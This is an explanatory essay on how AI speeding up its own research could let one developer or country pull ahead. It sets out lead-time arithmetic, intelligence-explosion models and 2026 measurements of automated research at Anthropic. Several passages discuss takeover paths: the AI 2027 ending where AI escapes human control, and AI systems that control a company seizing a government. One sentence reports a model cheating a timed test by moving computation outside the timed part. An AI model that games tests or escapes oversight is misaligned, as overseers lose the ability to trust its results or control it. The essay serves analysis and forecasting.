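In January 2021 Kokotajlo published a correction, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused the number of ideas a project holds in private with the time its rivals need to catch up. Many readers had objected to the step in which the leader keeps its lead for several years, but as far as he could tell, none had noticed this mistake.

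Suppose the field finds 100 ideas a year and the leader has 100 that nobody else knows. The runner-up needs a year to find as many, so the clock lead is one year. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas give a lead of a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would now need 1,000 private ideas.

Kokotajlo compared two projects that share nothing to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car passes each point three seconds after the first. He then imagined that 90% of the leading car's acceleration came from a strong wind, representing public ideas, that blows on both cars. In that case the distance between the cars still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks a great deal.

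In a made-up example, the leader learns 1,000 ideas a year after the field speeds up, 900 from public sources and 100 of its own. The runner-up learns the same 900 and finds 90 more. If the leader started 100 ideas ahead, it will be 110 ahead after a year, but at its new pace the runner-up can learn 110 ideas in less than six weeks.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a speed-up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He still believed a short lead could be decisive, but he now saw a strong automatic force working against any project that produces only a small part of the field's progress.

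### When the leader speeds up first

If a speedup reaches all developers at once, a lead measured in time shrinks, because rivals need less time to reach the leader's current level. But a laboratory that uses a strong model internally may speed up before its rivals do, and then its lead can grow.

Let the leader be L months ahead while both developers make one month of normal progress per month. The leader then speeds up by a factor s, and the runner-up does the same d months later. During those d months, the leader makes s × d months of normal progress and the runner-up makes d. The capability gap therefore grows by (s − 1)d:

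capability gap = L + (s − 1)d

After that both move at the same speed, so the gap stays the same size. The runner-up now covers s normal months in each calendar month, which gives

clock lead = (L + (s − 1)d) / s

The table starts with a lead of two months and uses a fourfold speed-up.

| Rivals follow after (d) | Capability gap in normal months | Clock lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 2 | 0.5 |
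| 1 month | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2 months | 8 | 2 |
| 6 months | 20 | 5 |
| 12 months | 38 | 9.5 |

The first row is Kokotajlo's correction, in which everyone speeds up together and the clock lead shrinks to a quarter. In the third row, the rivals speed up exactly two months after the leader, which is the length of the original lead, and the clock lead stays the same, as it does for the two cars without wind.

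Rearranging the second formula shows why:

clock lead = (1/s) × L + (1 − 1/s) × d

The clock lead is a weighted average of the old lead, L, and the rivals' delay, d. With a fourfold speed-up, the delay gets three-quarters of the weight. The clock lead can grow only if d is longer than L, and it never exceeds the longer of the two, however large the speed-up, s, becomes. But the capability gap grows without limit as s increases. If L and d are both two months and s is 100, the clock lead stays at two months, while the capability gap is 200 months of normal progress, more than sixteen years.

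The delay d depends on where the speed-up comes from. If it comes from a model of a certain strength, the runner-up will reach that strength after L months of normal progress, so d equals L. Rivals can speed up sooner if the leader sells them access to the model, or if they learn how it works. They will take longer if they can't get enough chips, or if the leader holds them back.

The fourfold speed-up is illustrative, but researchers have used similar figures. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses fourfold as a middle value for how much software progress would speed up if AI did all AI research.

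### Changing speeds, harder research and leaks

The formulas assume that the speed-up is constant, that research doesn't get harder, and that nothing leaks. Changing the first two assumptions affects the capability gap much more than the clock lead.

If AI speeds up research more as it improves, research speed s keeps rising. If the runner-up repeats the leader's path exactly two months later, the lead in calendar time stays at two months, but the gap in progress grows because it equals whatever the leader achieved in the last two months. That is about eight months of progress at normal speed when the leader's speed is four, and about sixteen when it is eight.

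Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, applies this reasoning to countries. It considers economies that grow faster as they get bigger, following the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets the pace. If one country starts at twice the size of another, it is six times as big by the time it has grown fivefold. But the smaller country still reaches each size a fixed number of years after the larger one. In this model the larger economy ends up with nearly all of the world's output, although its clock lead never changes. Trade weakens the conclusion, because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. One country could then outgrow the rest only if it began with more than half of world output.

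In the comments on the essay's LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson estimated how large such a gap might be for AI. At the pace of progress in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo helped write, a six-month lead would mean about a millionfold advantage in *effective compute*, or computing power adjusted for better software. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* cites an Epoch AI estimate that effective compute has been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, a millionfold advantage equals six years of progress.

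Research may also get harder after a burst of easy gains. Suppose both developers fall back to normal speed once they reach a certain level. In the case with a six-month delay, the leader was ahead by 20 months of normal progress. It reaches that level five months before the runner-up and makes only five months of normal progress in that time, so the gap shrinks from 20 months of progress to five. The lead in calendar time is still five months. If progress stops at that level, the runner-up catches up five months after the leader gets there.

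Leaks reduce both the progress gap and the clock lead. If half of the leader's extra 18 months of progress leaks to the runner-up, the gap falls to 11 normal months and the clock lead to 2.75 months. But a slow leak helps the rival less when progress is fast. If a rival needs six months to steal a method and make it work, the method is six normal months out of date at today's speed and 24 at four times that speed.

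Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether copying would also speed up. Kokotajlo argued that engineers in another country would still need months to take a product apart and learn how to make it, by which time it would be obsolete. He also expected spying to decline once AI systems did the sensitive work, because few people would know anything worth stealing. Davidson replied that AI should help people copy a design at least as much as it helps them invent one. He thought companies reveal more by selling and publishing than spies steal, as happened with OpenAI's o1. Kokotajlo had assumed that only one side would have strong AI, while Davidson had assumed both would. Kokotajlo accepted that copying could be almost as fast as invention if other countries had equally good AI, but he didn't expect them to have it in time.

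Sytsma puts copying and self-improvement into one equation for two competing countries or blocs. In each year, the gap between their technologies, measured in logarithms, changes by

φ + λ × (technology gap) + β × (deployment gap)

φ is a temporary head start, β is how much a country learns from using AI more widely, and λ is how the size of the gap affects its growth. If rivals copy the leader, λ is negative. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it. If better AI helps its owner build still better AI, λ is positive and the gap widens by itself, doubling in about 17 months at 0.5, the highest value in the report.

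Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. About a fifth ended with the two sides converging, whether the head start was three months or two years. A longer head start mainly made the other outcomes more extreme. Where investment responded quickly, the share of simulations in which the leader became 100 times richer within twenty years rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one.

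These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λ. Sytsma drew its values evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so more than 60% of the simulations assumed a self-reinforcing gap. Those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold outcomes. The equation also keeps λ constant. Sytsma notes that if rivals caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would settle at a very large but finite size.

### Which kind of lead gives power

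A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* asked whether a decisive advantage should depend on a developer's lead in ideas instead of its lead in time. Kokotajlo said it might, and called his model "a bit janky". He thought the best evidence would be a record of the years of lead needed for dominance falling as fast as the production of ideas rose.

How a general speedup affects a lead probably depends on how quickly the leader can use its advantage. An attack on computer networks may take days, so its success depends on how much better the attacker's tools are at that moment. The capability gap is a better measure of the lead than time for such attacks. New factories or weapons take months or years to build, so a rival only a short time behind can start the same project before the leader has finished.

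Forethought gives an example in an appendix on whether one company could outgrow the world. Factories, machines and other productive capital in the rest of the world are worth about $400 trillion. Suppose a company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. Its capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's, since nine doublings make $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double once a year just after AI can do all human work, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion. He therefore judged the outcome unlikely, but later thought it more plausible because the company might by then have much stronger AI and could develop robots that build more robots quickly.

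The clock lead also affects how hard other firms can bargain. In the *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* comments, Davidson pointed out that ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, could refuse a poor offer from the leading AI company and deal with the runner-up six months later. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get round ASML by hacking it, buying it or hiring away its staff. He also expected the leader to use its lead to slow its rivals, perhaps through political manoeuvres. That would make d longer and leave ASML without another buyer to wait for. Davidson agreed that the leader would have a massive advantage if it could delay its rivals for years, but doubted hacking would get it ASML's secrets, which are stored on offline machines and in people's heads.

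Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that neither measure is much of a guide to power over a country with nuclear weapons. He pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. Davidson conceded that his essay should have dealt with this. He thought that a large enough economic lead would eventually bring technology that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent could use them. If he is right, the size of the capability gap matters a great deal, but only beyond a threshold that nobody can yet locate.

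### Whether a firm could do it

Christiano granted that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would already need a large share of the world's spending, and he would call such a project a coalition of states.

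Kokotajlo was surprised by how much Christiano had granted, and suggested that they had been talking past each other. He imagined a company using lobbying and activism, with the help of advanced technology, to gain control of the US government rather than fight it. This would usually happen after AI systems had taken control of the company itself. On this view, the company needs to be ahead in persuasion and strategy, but doesn't need an army or most of the world's factories.

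His correction had assumed that the leader makes only a small part of the field's progress. He argued that even in a takeoff lasting several years, one corporation might do 30% of the strategically relevant research, and he thought this would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation, but the earlier example can be reworked with his 30%. Suppose the leader learns 700 public ideas a year and finds 300 of its own, while the runner-up learns the same 700 and finds 100. If the leader starts 100 ideas ahead, it will be 300 ahead after a year, and the runner-up will need four and a half months to learn that many. When the leader found only 10% of its ideas itself, the runner-up needed less than six weeks.

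In this example, most of the runner-up's progress comes from public ideas. If no one published anything, the leader would find 300 ideas a year and the runner-up 100. The leader would again be 300 ahead after a year, but the runner-up would need three years to find that many. So when every company keeps its ideas secret, the one that does the most research gains an advantage, even if its rivals are just as good at keeping secrets.

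Doing a large share of AI research helps a single firm most if better software alone can keep AI improving. Forethought argues that power could then become concentrated in one company, provided it got very far ahead. If progress also required better chips and more factories, the leader would depend on suppliers in many countries, who would share in its power. The company would also need its own government not to intervene, although officials would have strong national security reasons to do so.

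## Automated AI research inside one laboratory

Better software alone can keep improving AI only if each improvement helps enough with the next. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, so a better model can help its developer build a still better one. This loop is called *recursive self-improvement*, although some writers reserve the term for AI that designs its successor without human help. People who expect a hidden jump most often expect it to come from this loop, because a company can run it on models it never releases.

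### When the loop feeds itself

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with a toy example. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the AI runs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. But the easiest improvements are gone, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more papers. If it takes six, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

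If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and every later doubling is shorter still. If this pattern continued forever, progress would become infinite after eight months. Something would have to stop it before then, such as a physical limit on software efficiency.

Eth and Davidson express the difference between the two cases as a single number:

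r = doublings of software ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

They count software as having doubled when AI can do twice as much research on the same chips. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort gives more than one doubling of software, and the loop feeds itself. If r is below 1, the loop runs down. One doubling of software requires 1/r doublings of all the effort so far, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many AI researchers share that work, which gives

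time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before if r = 0.7, and 37% less time if r = 3. Progress can be fast at first even if each doubling takes longer than the last. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated r from the history of several fields. Their central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for a standard type of planning problem and 1.6 for one measure of reinforcement learning. Eth and Davidson concluded that r is probably above 1 for AI software today. The estimates support this only weakly, because they measure research effort by the number of researchers. Researchers also had more computing power every year, which may explain part of the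 progress. A follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models the first speed-up in more detail but relies heavily on the same estimates.

### Why experiments may hold it back

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million automated researchers sharing those chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

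An Astral Codex Ten essay on an earlier model of Davidson's explains how economists handle such a shortage. They combine the two inputs with a number, ρ, that sets how easily one can replace the other. With equal weights, which are only an illustration, the equation is

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Davidson chose ρ = −0.5, the value he found for the most similar parts of the economy. If labour and computing power both start at 1 and computing power stays there, ten times as much labour gives 2.3 times the output and a hundred times as much gives 3.3 times. Output never exceeds four times its starting level, however much labour is added. If ρ is zero instead, a hundred times the labour gives ten times the output, and output has no ceiling.

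Nobody knows how well labour can replace computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure this was inconclusive. Eth and Davidson accept that a shortage of chips would slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but point out that better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments.

AI may also help with only part of the work, producing what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose a training process has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one but can't improve the other. The whole process becomes about twice as efficient, and better AI for that step then adds little more. On a chart of the company's models, this would look like a jump followed by a return to the old pace.

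### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at this level on 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

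Anthropic drew the figures from its internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company listed the use of AI to judge AI's work as a problem, along with the lack of a standard method. The index also measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how important that work is, so Claude could lead a quarter of all tasks and still do much less than a quarter of what makes the next model better.

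OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress" towards that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

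AI working alone has looked less impressive in outside tests. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have appeared since.

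The best results come from tasks whose answers a computer can check. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked it to speed up the training of a small language model. It achieved an average speed-up of 52-fold, while a person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic excluded attempts in which the model cheated by moving the calculation outside the timed part of the test. An outside tester gave the model an unpublished research problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main ideas, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test those four. But the tester also found that the model was poor at judging which ideas were good, and warned that the problem was unusually easy to check.

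### From faster staff to faster progress

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a worker's output on given tasks. Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. The company estimated that its overall progress had less than doubled in speed, and that doubling it would take an uplift roughly ten times as large. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated the speed-up at about 1.75 times.

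One reason for the gap is that speeding up one stage of a job makes the other stages matter more. The usual formula for this, known as Amdahl's law, is

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that the faster stage used to take and s is how much faster it has become. By Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. If writing code used to take half of their time, an eightfold speed-up there would make the whole job only 1.8 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people checking the code have become the slowest stage.

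Another reason is that AI help doesn't add chips. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) compares this to the atomic bomb, which would not have arrived in half the time if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, training compute has grown at least fourfold a year, and the computing power needed for the same result has fallen by about two-thirds a year. Together that is a twelvefold gain a year. A company whose models improve twice as fast must gain 12 × 12 = 144-fold in a year. If its chips still supply only a factor of four, its algorithms must supply 36, which is more than three years of normal algorithmic progress.

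Staff can also overrate the help they get. In their first weeks of using Mythos Preview, people at Anthropic claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a method a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the enthusiastic claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

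Other evidence from the same time also suggests that Mythos Preview could assist researchers but not replace them. Of 18 staff who answered a survey, one thought the model could already do the job of an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic described a session in which the model ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished improving a program, most of which reran identical code to get a better measurement by chance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, warned that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like this one. It also objected that research could speed up substantially before AI can replace researchers, and that checking only for replacement would miss this speedup.

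### What people concluded in September

By September 2026 the evidence supported different readings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, asked where the intelligence explosion was and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Amodei wrote the same month that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen across the industry".

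Cunningham and colleagues tried to settle a narrower question: whether the loop could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They multiplied three quantities, and the loop feeds itself if the product is above 1:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

The return to research is close to Eth and Davidson's r. The researchers set it at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the ECI. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research productivity, a gain of about 15% per point. From staff reports of how much AI raised their productivity, the researchers estimated that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

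At 9%, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, but it still amplifies any other source of progress. An outside push worth one doubling leads to a further 0.6 of a doubling, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 doublings. A company's progress could therefore speed up a great deal even if the loop never became self-sustaining.

The 9% is a rough figure, and the researchers expect it to rise. The 15% threshold could also change. They assumed that research effort triples each year, but they cite OpenAI's statement in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort has grown faster than they assumed, each unit of effort has achieved less, and the loop needs more than 15%. The companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments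 and running AI agents.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the first detailed outside measurement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal test scores, training data and staff. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own index, the AECI (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other sources of error.

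The public scores up to July had instead suggested a single jump with Mythos Preview and then a return to the old pace. METR could add three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October and were all better than any model the public had seen.

The old rate was 13.6 points a year, so METR's central estimate of a pace 1.9 times as fast adds about 12 extra points in a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend line in April, so later models must have added about as much again. At the low end of METR's interval, 1.5 times the old rate, the extra gain is only about 7 points, and Mythos Preview's jump nearly explains it. The case for a lasting speed-up therefore depends on METR's central estimate and on models that outsiders can't test.

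METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. This fits Anthropic's earlier statement that people, not AI, had found the advance behind Mythos Preview. METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR called this figure uncertain. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

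Readers have to take much of this on trust because, although METR could publish its main conclusions freely, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is right, Anthropic has methods its rivals lack, and no index measures that lead. METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

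Staff who used the best internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Anthropic's estimate from the spring implied that doubling the pace of progress would require about a 40-fold productivity gain. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain speeds it up by a factor of about 1.3 and a twelvefold gain by about 1.6. METR's speed-up estimate is an average over a year in which gains were mostly well below twelvefold, so AI has probably sped up progress more than Anthropic expected. Staff exaggeration can't explain the difference, because if the true gains were smaller, the difference would be larger.

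In August Anthropic judged that its models had not yet reached the threshold in its safety policy, which is AI speeding up progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. In its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with a true figure above or below 2, so the disagreement is partly about how cautious to be when the estimate is that close to the threshold.

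There is more disagreement about what comes next. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks over that period. But compounding requires the pace to keep rising, not just to stay at 1.9 times the old one. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time, which points towards compounding. Three new models in four months are too few to show whether the pace is still rising or rose only once. CNA also reports that METR thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

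### What the measured speed-up does to a lead

METR's figures can replace the invented fourfold speed-up in the formulas for the capability gap and the clock lead. The table again starts with a lead of two months. Each cell gives the capability gap in months of normal progress, followed by the clock lead in months.

| Rivals speed up after | Speed-up of 1.3 | Speed-up of 1.9 | Speed-up of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
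| 0 months | 2.0 / 1.5 | 2.0 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 0.7 |
| 2 months | 2.6 / 2.0 | 3.8 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 2.0 |
| 6 months | 3.8 / 2.9 | 7.4 / 3.9 | 14.0 / 4.7 |
| 12 months | 5.6 / 4.3 | 12.8 / 6.7 | 26.0 / 8.7 |

Anthropic's speed-up had lasted about a year when METR measured it. If no rival had sped up, Anthropic would have gained almost 11 months of normal progress on all of them. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied on Epoch's index in October, so either OpenAI has sped up too, or most of Anthropic's gain is in models that it hasn't released. OpenAI uses coding agents heavily, so its own speed-up probably explains at least part of the missing lead. METR studied only Anthropic, so nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable figure for OpenAI.

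A speed-up inside one company is hard to see from published scores. The index score of Anthropic's best public model rose from 155.2 in February (Claude Opus 4.6) to 169 in late September (Opus 5.5), about 22 points a year, compared with 14 for the record. But Epoch also revised its scores in that period, raising Astra's from 166 in September to 169 in October. Subtracting three points lowers Anthropic's rate to about 17 a year, which few people would take for a doubling. Withholding models hides more of the speed-up, because a three-month wait before release normally hides about 3.5 points of progress but hides nearly seven at 1.9 times the pace.

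Spending may show the change sooner. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking capital's share of AI research spending, among other measures. If AI does more of the research, a company should spend a rising share of its research budget on computing power and a falling share on salaries. Publicly traded companies must publish accounts, though these may not separate research computing from computing for customers. The paper also suggests measuring whether AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work. During one week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety.

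### One firm pulling ahead in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of how automated AI research might let a single company pull ahead. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds its models mainly to speed up its own research and keeps the strongest ones for its staff. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. They improve three times as fast by January 2027 and four times as fast in March.

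In the fictional scenario AI 2027, a shortage of computing power limits how much automated researchers speed up progress. In March 2027 the company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model that writes code better than any person, but its progress on algorithms is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. By September it has 300,000 copies of a better model, which think about 50 times as fast as people and are better at research. Progress is then limited to about 50 times the speed without AI, because experiments still need chips.

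But China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models early in 2027, and by that autumn China's national project is only about two months behind. When research runs at 50 times the normal speed, a two-month lead equals 100 months of progress at the normal speed, or more than eight years. The story then has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI escapes human control, and one in which OpenBrain slows down and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

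Mowshowitz thinks METR's result is several months ahead of the scenario's timetable. The scenario's multipliers apply only to algorithms, while METR's applies to the models' overall progress, so the two can't be compared directly. By the earlier arithmetic, if chips grow at the normal rate, overall progress 1.9 times as fast requires algorithms to improve about three times as fast. OpenBrain reaches that rate in January 2027, and METR's figure is for October 2026. The scenario's other main claim, that one firm stays clearly ahead of its American rivals, has less support so far.
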